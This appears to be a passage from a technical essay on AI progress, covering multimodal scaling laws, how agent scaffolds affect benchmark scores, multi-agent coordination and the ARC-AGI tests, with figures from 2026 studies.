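Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, reached a less cheerful result with 268 sparse models trained on text, images and sound. Their formula for the loss on text is

L = E + A / (N × e^(c(1 − h)))^α + B / (D × e^(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂))^β

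Here h, h₁ and h₂ are the shares of text, images and sound in the training data. The constant c measures how much sharing the network changes its effective size. If v₁ is positive, images act like extra text, and if it is negative, they act like missing text. (The full version also reduces D when data repeats.)

The fitted value of v₁ was −0.56. For a model trained on a trillion text tokens, adding 100 billion image tokens would do as much harm through this term as removing about 50 billion text tokens. The constant c was negative for all three kinds of data. When text makes up a tenth of the training data, the network handles text as if it had 66% of its parameters. The corresponding figures are 47% for images and 19% for sound. In this formula, the harm to text shrinks as models grow but never becomes a benefit, whereas Aghajanyan's formula predicts a benefit for any large enough model.

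Two other studies from 2026 suggest that multimodal data has a small benefit or almost no effect on text prediction. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted text loss and multimodal loss separately in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. With three multimodal tokens for every ten text tokens, matching the text loss of a text-only model took 16.9% more compute in total. Adding that many tokens to an unchanged run would take 30% more, so the compute spent on text fell by about 10%. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Language Modeling* that adding video without captions very slightly improved the prediction of ordinary web text, while adding captioned images made it slightly worse. They attribute the decline to the unusual style of the captions rather than to the images.

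The disagreement probably comes from how each team built its models. Khandelwal's models had to produce images as well as interpret them, and when the team measured the two tasks separately, text helped with interpreting images but interfered with producing them. Tong's models also produced images, but they used separate blocks of the network for text and pictures, and their performance on text hardly declined. All of these effects are small compared with the tenfold increases in compute that scaling laws deal with.

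### The best split between parameters and data

There is much less agreement on how to divide a larger compute budget between parameters and tokens. The table gives the exponents for the best number of each.

| Study | Network | Loss measured on | Parameters grow as | Tokens grow as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues | dense | average of all data | C^0.53 | C^0.47 |
| Shukor and colleagues | sparse | average of all data | C^0.36 | C^0.66 |
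| Tong and colleagues | dense | text | C^0.47 | C^0.53 |
| Tong and colleagues | dense | images | C^0.37 | C^0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues | sparse | text | C^0.41 | C^0.59 |
| Tong and colleagues | sparse | images | C^0.36 | C^0.64 |
| Wu and colleagues | sparse | text | C^0.65 | C^0.35 |
| Wu and colleagues | sparse | multimodal data | C^0.62 to C^0.69 | C^0.31 to C^0.38 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | sparse | text or images | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
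| Khandelwal and colleagues | sparse | sound | C^0.62 | C^0.38 |

With 100 times the compute, a team following Shukor's result for sparse models would use about 5 times as many parameters and 20 times as many tokens, while a team following Wu's result for text would use about 20 times as many parameters and 5 times as many tokens.

Some of the gaps are small enough to be noise. When Shukor and colleagues refitted their law to random resamples of their runs, the parameter exponent varied with a standard deviation of 0.09, so their exponent for dense models is compatible with Tong's for text. The gap between the sparse results is much too large to explain this way. One likely cause is that the teams count parameters differently. Khandelwal and colleagues include experts that are idle for a given token, while the others count only active ones. Wu and colleagues also leave out the vocabulary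 tables, and their smallest model has just 71 million active parameters. Leaving out these tables in small models pushed Kaplan's exponent too high, and it may have done the same here.

If Tong and colleagues are right, a single dense network can't suit both images and text. A trillion-parameter model would need 51 times as much image data relative to text as a billion-parameter model. Making the network sparse halves the gap between the image and text exponents. Tian and colleagues found that enlarging the image encoder soon stopped helping if the language model stayed the same size, and that the best encoder size grew with the language model. Developers of late-fusion models who attach the same encoder to language models of every size are therefore probably wasting some compute.

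Loss falls at about the same rate in Shukor's models as in text-only ones, which is the important point for a forecaster. The dispute over the split has more bearing on how much data a company needs than on whether scaling works.

### Does it make models more capable?

Wu and colleagues provide the most interesting evidence that training on images can improve a model's performance on text tasks. They trained models on the same 250 billion tokens of text, and also trained some of the models on 75 billion multimodal tokens. The two groups did about equally well on average across 16 text benchmarks, but the multimodal models did better on puzzles about mazes and maps described entirely in words. Their lead was marginal at 71 million active parameters and substantial at 3 billion.

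This test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the images, because the multimodal models had 30% more training, some of it on text that accompanied the images. A third group of models trained on 75 billion extra tokens of ordinary text would show how much of the gain came from the images. Still, it would be odd if ordinary extra training helped with mazes and almost nothing else.

The benefit in the other direction, from text to images, seems to be stronger. Tong and colleagues found that adding text to a fixed amount of image data consistently improved the images a model produced. They also found that models answered questions about pictures better after training on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion tokens of text, captioned images or video than after training on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. By contrast, Cheng found that reinforcement learning on maths didn't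 reliably help with other tasks. Pretraining on varied data seems to improve general ability more than extra practice on the test itself.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 only 4 of 10 points for visual processing in 2025. In Wu's 2026 experiments, showing the 3-billion-parameter model three worked examples before a question raised its average score on multimodal tests by 2.4 points. Most of the gain came from spatial questions. On tests of reading or recognising what was in an image, the examples left scores unchanged or lowered them. Wu's models are tiny compared with commercial ones, so these results are better evidence of what is hard to learn than of what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

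Scores on picture questions can also be misleading, because a model may not need the picture. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) estimated that in VQA, a popular benchmark, the question alone supplied nearly 90% of the information a model could learn to use, and only about 6% required seeing the picture and the question together. For example, if most questions about the colour of a banana have the answer "yellow", a model can learn to give that answer without using the picture. In NLVR2, a benchmark designed to prevent this, the task is to judge whether a sentence is true of two photographs. People get 96% right, and a model that ignores either the photographs or the sentence can only guess. When Ma and Narayanan trained an older model on NLVR2, some runs never did better than guessing.

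In a simpler task used to study the reason, a model receives an image of one digit and a recording of another, and has to give the last digit of their sum. Neither input alone gives any information about the answer. Adding unmatched images and recordings never helped, however many there were. With matched pairs, the model stayed at chance until it had about 2,900 different pairs and had seen pairs about 40,000 times in total, counting repeats. Then it began to improve. The jump was sudden even in an ordinary measure of loss, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain it. The result comes from small models on a toy problem, but it suggests that training on huge amounts of silent video and separate text may not teach a model how the two relate.

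### Robots

Tong and colleagues also tested whether general training helps a machine navigate. Their model takes four frames from a robot's camera and a movement command written as ordinary text, and predicts the camera's next view. To plan a route, a program tests sequences of eight moves, 120 at a time, and looks for the one whose predicted final view best matches a picture of the goal.

Training on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of general data produced better routes than training on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. Of the general data, plain video helped most. With the total fixed at 200 billion tokens, raising the share of navigation data above 1% brought hardly any improvement. The model learned most of what it needed to predict movement from video, and relatively little from records of a robot's own actions.

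The navigation results come from recorded journeys and are scored on how closely a planned route matches the real one. A robot that has to grip a cup also deals with weight, friction and touch, which video mostly leaves out. Shukor and colleagues mention imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy recorded actions, among the fields where researchers have found scaling laws. But a network that copies each movement a little more closely won't necessarily finish more jobs, and counting finished jobs takes physical trials, which are much slower than computing a loss. The evidence that robot control scales predictably is therefore much weaker than the evidence for text.

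### Can video make up for a shortage of text?

Tong and colleagues argue for training on video because good text is running out, while the visual world offers an endless supply of data. They are probably right about the quantity, but video will relieve the shortage only if models can learn from it what they would have learned from the missing text.

So far, pretraining on images, sound and video has helped with text only slightly. The most favourable figure is Wu's reduction of about 10% in the compute used for text, and in Khandelwal's experiments images made the loss on text worse. The clearest gain for text tasks was in spatial puzzles. There is little reason to expect street scenes to replace missing text about contract law, although recorded lectures might, since they contain a lot of language.

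Useful images and sound can be scarce too. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a second pass through the same images was worth 63% as much as new ones, a third pass 23% and a fifth 3%. Sound kept its value a little longer, with a third pass worth 43%. Earlier work found that text could be repeated about four times with little loss, though repetition may work less well for sparse models, whatever the type of data. If Ma and Narayanan's result holds for large models, tasks that combine sight and language need matched data, which is rarer than raw video. Video gives companies more training data and should improve their models' grasp of the physical world, but a forecast that counts every video token as a replacement for a text token is too optimistic.

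### What remains of the grounding objection

Harnad's dictionary argument has fared badly as a prediction about what machines could do. Models trained almost entirely on text can answer questions about the world, and engineers can connect a finished language model to an image encoder, which is much like the shortcut he rejected. This works about as well as training on text and images together from the start. Harnad was right that recognising things is hard, but neural networks learned to do it, as he had suggested they might.

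A milder version of the objection, that some things are hard but not impossible to learn from text, still has some support. If the gain on Wu's maze puzzles came from the images, the models learned something from them that they had not learned from 250 billion tokens of text, though much more text might have closed the gap.

Tong's model learned most of what it needed for navigation from other people's video, which weakens the claim that competence requires a body, at least for that task. Whether skilled work with the hands requires one is still an open question.

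This evidence does not address the claim about meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, separate five senses of "grounding" and argue that the central one is reference, or whether something inside the system is about a particular thing in the world. They think reference depends on the system's causal history. Training on human feedback may give a text-only model the right kind of history, while a model trained on images might still lack it, so cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that even a robot that communicates successfully only shuffles symbols, because its programmers decided what counts as success, and it compares the robot to a model of lactation, which produces no milk. Someone who holds this view could accept every measurement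 above, because the objection is not about how well the robot performs.

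## Agent scaffolds: how they work and how much they add

A language model can only write text. When that text includes a command to run a program, the scaffold, which many engineers now call a harness, runs the program and returns the output to the model. An agent's test score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, as Guo, Hao and colleagues argue in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). A forecaster who extends a trend in such scores needs to know how much each contributes.

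### Fixing a bug, step by step

Suppose a customer reports that an online shop charges postage twice when a basket contains a gift card. An agent might fix it like this:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. It contains general instructions, the bug report, notes about the project and a description of each tool the model can use.
2. The model writes a short plan, then asks to use a tool, in a format the scaffold can recognise. It wants to search the code for the word "postage".
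3. The scaffold checks the request against its rules, runs the search in a sealed-off copy of the project, and adds the results to the conversation.
4. The model reads the whole conversation again, including the results, and asks for another action. It might write a test that reproduces the double charge, change a line of code and run the test. It might also give a side job, such as reading the payment company's documentation, to a second copy of the model, which starts with an empty conversation and reports back in a paragraph.
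5. After dozens of steps, the conversation has almost filled the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once. The scaffold asks the model for a summary and replaces most of the conversation with it.
6. The model announces that it has finished. The scaffold runs the project's tests, and either sends the failures back to the model or submits the changes.

The model's parameters stay the same throughout, so whatever it finds out about the shop has to be in the conversation or in a file. All this rereading adds up. If each of 90 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the last step reads 90,000 tokens, but the whole job reads about 4 million. (Companies charge much less for text the model has just processed.)

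The example uses all the main parts of a scaffold:

| Part | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Carry out actions the model asks for | Searching code, editing files, running tests |
| Context management | Controls what the model reads at each step | Replacing the conversation with a summary |
| Memory | Keeps information outside the conversation | Notes about the project |
| Planning | Breaks the job into steps | The short plan at the start |
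| Sub-agents | Do side jobs in separate conversations | Reading the documentation |
| Verification | Checks the work before accepting it | Running the tests at the end |

Context management matters because models get worse as the conversation grows. Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, gave agents office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails, and varied only the amount of material to look through. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of tasks with 8,000 tokens of material and 15% with 256,000. In one failure, an agent had to find certain products in a shop that had more than 200. It fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped.

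Summarising the conversation didn't help. With 128,000 tokens of material, it lowered GPT-5.2's score from 39% to 36%. Letting the model write a small program that called the tools and returned only the final result raised the score to 49%. Such a program can go through every page of a catalogue without stopping early, and the model never has to read the pages.

Verification can be simple. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed in *ReCreate* that coding agents sometimes saved their changes in a way that left the final submission empty. Telling the agent to look at its submission before finishing could raise the pass rate by over 2%. Checks matter more on long jobs. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right, a check that catches and repairs half its mistakes raises its chance of finishing a hundred-step job from 37% to 61%.

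An agent's stated confidence in its work is a poor substitute for checking that work. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents how confident they were after each task. The agents had solved 93% of the tasks, but their average confidence was 32%, and their confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

### From ReAct to the companies' own agents

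The basic loop comes from ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternates between writing down its reasoning and taking an action. In 2023, an open-source program called AutoGPT put GPT-4 in a loop and let it set its own sub-goals. It attracted a lot of attention, but it often repeated the same steps without making progress.

SWE-agent, from 2024, made a smaller change that worked better. It gave the model commands designed for language models, such as a file viewer that shows a limited part of a file at a time. Guo and colleagues credit it with being the first to show experimentally that redesigning this interface, without changing the model, can substantially raise scores on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software.

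AI companies then built their own scaffolds, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They also began training models to plan, use tools and recover from errors, partly through reinforcement learning. This makes the model and the scaffold harder to separate, because a company can design a scaffold for its model and train the model to work in it.

### How much does the scaffold change the score?

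Changing the scaffold while keeping the model and tasks fixed shows how much the scaffold adds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered predictions and then tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, which tests whether an assistant can browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. The first scaffold was a plain ReAct loop. In the second, a planner split up the task, an actor carried out the pieces and a rater reviewed the work. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without using any tools, then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

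On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 points for GPT-5.5.

Opus's 28-point gap between scaffolds probably overstates what a better loop adds. The ReAct scaffold also had different tools, with no text editor and a web browser instead of a search tool. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and they helped Opus by about the same amount. Starace had turned off the models' reasoning mode, so a scaffold that made the model plan may have replaced thinking it would normally have done. A software fault also crashed many of Opus's runs, mostly in the two scaffolds that did better. The 28-point figure leaves those runs out, and counting them as wrong answers cuts the gap to 14 points.

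Other benchmarks also show large gaps. *AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffolds on ten long tasks, such as building a board game in stages. Nadgir and colleagues used CORE-Bench, where an agent must reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The table shows both studies' results alongside those from GAIA and LOCA-bench.

| Benchmark | Model | Worse scaffold | Better scaffold |
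|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, harder questions | Opus 4.7 | 56% (ReAct) | 84% (planner, actor and rater) |
| AgencyBench | Opus 4.5 | 47% (OpenAI's) | 71% (Anthropic's) |
| AgencyBench | GPT-5.2 | 54% (Anthropic's) | 59% (OpenAI's) |
| LOCA-bench, 128,000 tokens | Opus 4.5 | 27% (Anthropic's) | 49% (ReAct plus Anthropic's tool for calling tools from a program) |
| CORE-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 51% (CORE-Agent) | 95% (Codex) |
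| CORE-Bench | Opus 4.6 | 82% (OpenCode) | 100% (CORE-Agent) |

No single scaffold was best across these models and benchmarks. CORE-Agent was the worst scaffold for GPT-5.4 and the best for Opus 4.6. On AgencyBench, Anthropic's scaffold raised Opus 4.5's score by 20.5 points over Li and colleagues' general-purpose scaffold, while OpenAI's raised GPT-5.2's by only 1.3. On LOCA-bench, Anthropic's scaffold lowered Opus 4.5's score to 27%, from 34% with a plain loop. It encouraged Opus to launch sub-agents, but Opus didn't give them the tools they needed, so they filled the conversation with useless text. Opus then had to start again with less room, and made up some of the details it was supposed to look up.

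Nadgir and colleagues read the logs to find out why. When a paper's code didn't run, agents that fixed the specific fault succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for agents that rewrote the code from scratch. Agents in Codex chose the direct fix 82% of the time, compared with 49% in CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 also read its answer off an image of a graph in 56% of CORE-Agent runs and 1% of Codex runs, often after its first approach had failed. The scaffold therefore changed which methods the model used, and some of those methods were bad.

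### How much of the difference is noise?

The same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. In a comparison on ten jobs, like AgencyBench's, a scaffold could easily look better by luck. The drop on LOCA-bench is five or six tasks out of 75.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared the effect of swapping an agent's scaffold with the effect of rerunning the same agent. It tested seven models in three scaffolds that programmers use, on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks. Swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same one. Where the data could put a limit on the difference between two scaffolds, the difference was at most 2 to 5 points. The exceptions depended on the model. The OpenCode scaffold was 8 to 9 points behind with one model and 14 points ahead with another.

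*MedicalHarness* (2026) reports similar results from 8,025 runs on medical tasks. The choice of model accounted for 58% of the variation in results, the scaffold for 12%, the particular combination of the two for 12%, and chance for 18%. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models' compliance with banking rules under five scaffolds. The models' average compliance ranged only from 87% to 92% depending on the scaffold. One Qwen model went from the most compliant to the least when it had to search for the rules, but the differences between models next to each other in the ranking were small enough to be chance.

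These results fit together if most well-made scaffolds are about equally good and a bad match between model and scaffold greatly reduces performance. The public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, shows large differences between scaffolds, but it is better evidence of what tuning for one test can achieve than of what someone would gain by switching scaffolds at work. Guo and colleagues looked at 20 models that had results with at least three scaffolds, and the median gap between a model's best and worst results was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 got 58% in Anthropic's own Claude Code and 76% in a scaffold called Meta-Harness. But people often tune a scaffold for the benchmark before they submit it, and the gap between best and worst tends to widen with every entry.

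A better model usually helps more than a better scaffold. With the scaffold fixed, the score on the same leaderboard rose from 35% with GPT-5 to 65% with GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Do fixed-scaffold tests understate models?

One common view is that scaffolds bring out ability a model already has. Changing the scaffold doesn't change the model's parameters, so a model that can do a task in one scaffold must in some sense have had the ability in another. On this view, a test with one fixed scaffold gives only a lower bound on the model's ability. Opus 4.5 solved at most 90% of the CORE-Bench tasks in any one scaffold, but it solved every task in at least one. Starace also cites an earlier result in which more careful preparation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from 33% to 62%.

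*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compares two versions of a Codex-based agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that don't explain their rules. One version was instructed to keep working until the task was complete, and the other to stop and report when it was unsure. Nobody read the reports. A short script replied with a reminder of the goal and an instruction to continue. The version that stopped to report scored 1.4 to 7.3 points higher on average, depending on the model and how long it could reason. The same change helped in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes but made no consistent difference on Terminal-Bench.

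This is best described as unlocking, since the agent got no new information. But stopping to report also made the agent do more work, which raised its computing costs on the puzzle games by 2% to 52%. Rodionov can't tell whether the agent used its information better or thought for longer. Some scaffolds also do part of the job themselves. In another experiment, a script took over the decision to restart a lost game. It closed a third to three-fifths of the gap with a scaffold built specially for these games, even though the agent already knew the rule for when to restart. Some of that improvement should be credited to the person who wrote the script.

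The best score across many scaffolds can overstate a model's ability. To get Opus 4.5's perfect score on CORE-Bench, someone would have to know in advance which scaffold would solve each task. People also adjust scaffolds after seeing how they fail on a benchmark, and those adjustments may not help with other work. So I think a record score in a tuned scaffold is weak evidence that a model will show the same ability elsewhere, just as a low score in an unfamiliar scaffold is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

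For a forecast, what matters most is whether the understatement changes over time. Suppose agents can really do tasks twice as long as a test shows, and the length doubles every six months. If the factor of two stays the same, the forecast is always six months late, but its slope is right. If newer models gain more from a good scaffold than older ones did, a test with a fixed simple scaffold makes progress look too slow, and if they gain less, it makes progress look too fast. (METR has compared two test set-ups directly, which bears on its own trend.)

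Mixing the two kinds of test is worse. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the example of two models that score 62 and 58. The difference is evidence about the models if both ran in the same scaffold. If each ran in its own, the scores compare two complete agents, and the higher-scoring agent could contain the weaker model. Either kind of score can make a useful trend, but a trend that switches between them is hard to interpret.

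### Does training absorb the scaffold?

People used to get better answers by telling a model to think step by step. Companies now train models to do this, so the instruction is mostly unnecessary. Models may also be learning to plan, recover from errors and do the rest of what scaffolds now help them do. If so, a clever scaffold gives people performance that next year's model would have without it, and the scaffold's gains don't add to that model's gains.

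The SWE-bench Verified results that Guo and colleagues collected seem to show this. The table gives each model's lowest and highest scores and the share of the worse scaffold's failures that the better one eliminated.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Gap in points | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 23% |
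| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 | 18% |

Opus 4.5 scored lowest with mini-SWE-agent, which is only about 100 lines of code. The model scored less than a point higher with OpenHands, a far more elaborate scaffold. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports the same trend in its own comparisons, where complex scaffolds added 10 to 14 points for weaker models and less for stronger ones. Very weak models were an exception, because they couldn't use a complex scaffold reliably.

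But a model that already scores 77% has only 23 points left to gain. Better scaffolds have eliminated a fairly steady share of failures, about a fifth to a third. The exact percentages don't mean much, because the results come from different sources and settings. Even so, the shrinking gap in points is weak evidence that scaffolds are becoming unnecessary.

Rodionov's results have the same problem. The scaffold built for the puzzle games led the better general-purpose one by 18 points with GPT-5.5 and by 7 with the newer GPT-5.6-sol at its highest reasoning setting. The smaller lead looks like absorption, but the share of the general scaffold's missed points that the special one recovered rose from 28% with GPT-5.5 to 76% with GPT-5.6-sol, when it scored 98%. The special scaffold's extra computation did fall a lot, from about four and a half times as much as the general one used to one and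 a half times.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Within Anthropic's family of models, this held on the easier GAIA questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku, the smallest model, to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Plausibly, models learn during training to do what a scaffold does on tasks they find easy, but still benefit from one on tasks at the limit of their abilities. That limit shifts as models improve, so scaffolds could always be useful even if no particular one stays useful for long. The problems with the ReAct comparison also apply here, so this needs a cleaner test.

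Training can also make a model better at using one scaffold than others. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites an experiment that trained the same model with reinforcement learning in different scaffolds. Training added 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the model's own scaffold, and 22.6 points in Codex. Presumably the model already knew how to work in Qwen Code but had to learn to use Codex. On LOCA-bench, Anthropic's version of the tool for calling other tools from a program raised Opus's score to 49%, while a home-made version raised it to 40%. Zeng and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's version is closer to what Claude saw in training.

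Forecasters should avoid counting the same gain twice when they extrapolate. If a new scaffold adds 10 points this year and the next model adds 10 points in a simple scaffold, the combined gain may be much less than 20. A trend in the best agents' scores already includes progress in both models and scaffolds, so a forecaster shouldn't add more for better scaffolds. Someone who expects scaffolds to improve much faster than before would need a separate argument, such as that agents can now improve scaffolds themselves. Hao and colleagues had one agent read another's logs and rewrite its instructions, tools and memory, and the resulting scaffolds beat human-designed ones in their tests. That could save a lot of engineering work, but it doesn't show that the gains would persist with the next model.

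### Many agents at once

If one agent can do a day's work, a thousand copies can do a thousand days' work, as long as it consists of a thousand separate jobs. How much extra copies help with a single job depends on how well the job can be divided and whether anyone can recognise a correct answer.

In the simplest team, each agent attempts the whole problem without communicating with the others, and a check picks out a success. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of including at least one success. This method suits problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs.

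Without such a check, the team has to vote or combine its answers, and copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. By a standard statistical formula, N answers whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no team, however large, is worth more than 5. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small pilot to estimate how many agents add independent evidence. That number levels off in some teams, as it does in the formula, but keeps growing slowly in others.

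Agents that talk to each other can divide up the work, but they also have to read each other's messages. If every agent sends one message to every other agent, 8 agents send 56 messages and 100 agents send 9,900. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that token use grew with the square of the number of agents, and that performance often rose and then fell as agents were added. In algebra and formal logic, extra agents mostly made performance worse. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall in how much each agent contributes.

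Agents also communicate badly with each other. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) describes an experiment in which two agents each had different information about a problem that one agent could solve alone. The pairs did worse than the best solo results, and some agents made up facts that neither had stated. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises an earlier study that tested seven team frameworks on more than 200 tasks and often found minimal gains over a single agent. Common failures included unclear roles and agents stopping too early.

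The boldest claim is that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent is reasonably good. According to *PACE* (2026), Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks and found that adding agents lowered scores on tasks where one agent already got more than about 45% right. Teams helped with financial analysis, which can be split into parts, but hurt on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. *PACE* gives two reasons to doubt the 45% threshold. A good agent has less room to improve, which can look like a threshold. Teams also use more computation, which may explain their gains on hard tasks better than teamwork does. A fair test would give the single agent as much computation as the team.

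Better organisation seems to raise the limit. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) replaces direct messages with a shared, searchable board. Each agent sees only a fixed number of posts at a time, ranked by relevance and by how often other agents have cited them, so the amount it reads doesn't grow with the number of agents. With this design, performance kept improving up to 128 agents. On CORE-Bench, by contrast, GPT-5.4 scored 95%, 97%, 92% and 97% when allowed up to 1, 3, 6 and 9 sub-agents at once. These scores show no clear trend, but they were already so close to 100% that there was little room for improvement.

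If the capacity for running agents keeps growing at the rate Epoch AI estimates, agents could fix nearly a hundred times as many separate bugs in three years, if there are that many to fix. But a forecaster who counts each extra agent as an extra worker on one large project assumes that somebody will solve the problem of coordinating them, and there is still little evidence for that.

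## Unfamiliar problems and learning on the job

A company can run a thousand copies of an agent, but they all have the skills their model learned in training, and its parameters don't change as they work. Some critics see this as the main weakness of this approach to AGI. They think general intelligence is the ability to acquire skills nobody prepared you for, and that engineers are scaling up skill instead.

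### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, an AI researcher, made the argument precise in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He pointed out that a program can become very good at almost anything if its designers give it enough built-in knowledge or practice, so a high score says little about intelligence. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. For a single task, the core of his formula is:

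value of the task × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it gets while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples don't reveal. Suppose two programs become equally good at a game with a value of 1 and a difficulty of 0.8, and both have priors of 0.2. If the first needed experience of 0.2 and the second needed 1.8, the first scores 2 and the second scores 0.4, although an ordinary benchmark would give them the same mark.

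Chollet measured these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, as Legg and Hutter did, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. He therefore designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, that tries to hold priors and experience fixed. Its puzzles assume only what he thinks people are born with: a sense of objects, of agents with goals, of small numbers and of basic geometry. Here is an invented puzzle in the same style, in which # is a blue cell, o a yellow one and a dot an empty one:

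```
Example 1                   Example 2                   Test
input      output           input      output           input
# # # .    # # # .          # # # #    # # # #          # # # . # # #
# . # .    # o # .          # . . .    # . . .          # . # . # . .
# # # .    # # # .          # # # #    # # # #          # # # . # # #
```

Most people quickly see that yellow fills closed shapes but not open ones, so the answer is the test grid with one yellow cell inside the left-hand shape. Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and each has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

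Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use this test on systems with more priors than it assumes. Language models trained on much of the internet have far more, so they were never quite the right subjects. Their low scores were striking given this advantage, but high scores are harder to interpret because they may reflect the extra priors.

### From 0% to 100%

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and has made two harder ones. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first test and about 300 seconds on one from the second.

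ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The score for each level is the ratio of the human baseline number of moves to the agent's, squared, so an agent that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

The table combines ARC Prize's *Results* with the foundation's earlier reports, including its June 2025 tests and its account of that year's competition. A dash means these sources give no cost.

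| Date | System | Test | Score | Cost per puzzle or game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ARC-AGI-2 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| 2025 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 |
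| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | about $340 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | – |

The o3 result convinced Chollet that a model could adapt to new tasks. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he described earlier language models as storing small programs, which they could fetch and apply but not recombine. He thought o3 could recombine them by searching through possible chains of reasoning. He also said that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to the same result, which supported his view that pretraining alone was not enough. But OpenAI was able to add the missing idea to an existing language model.

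People were still cheaper, since a person would solve a puzzle for about $5. OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75% of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training.

High scores on ARC-AGI-2 are less convincing. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning included the number code that ARC puzzles use for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The foundation believes that companies, perhaps by accident, trained their models on so many similar puzzles that the models had less need to adapt. The colour code shows that Gemini had learned the format, but it doesn't show how much this raised its score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the broader objection that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

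The third test was meant to be harder to prepare for, because its hidden games differ from the public ones. ARC Prize had expected that even successful models would need many more moves than people. Instead, GPT-6 Astra used fewer than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. It wrote itself compact notes on the rules and planned from them. (The 99.9% depends on a scaffold that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves; with only its own notes, it got 62.7%.)

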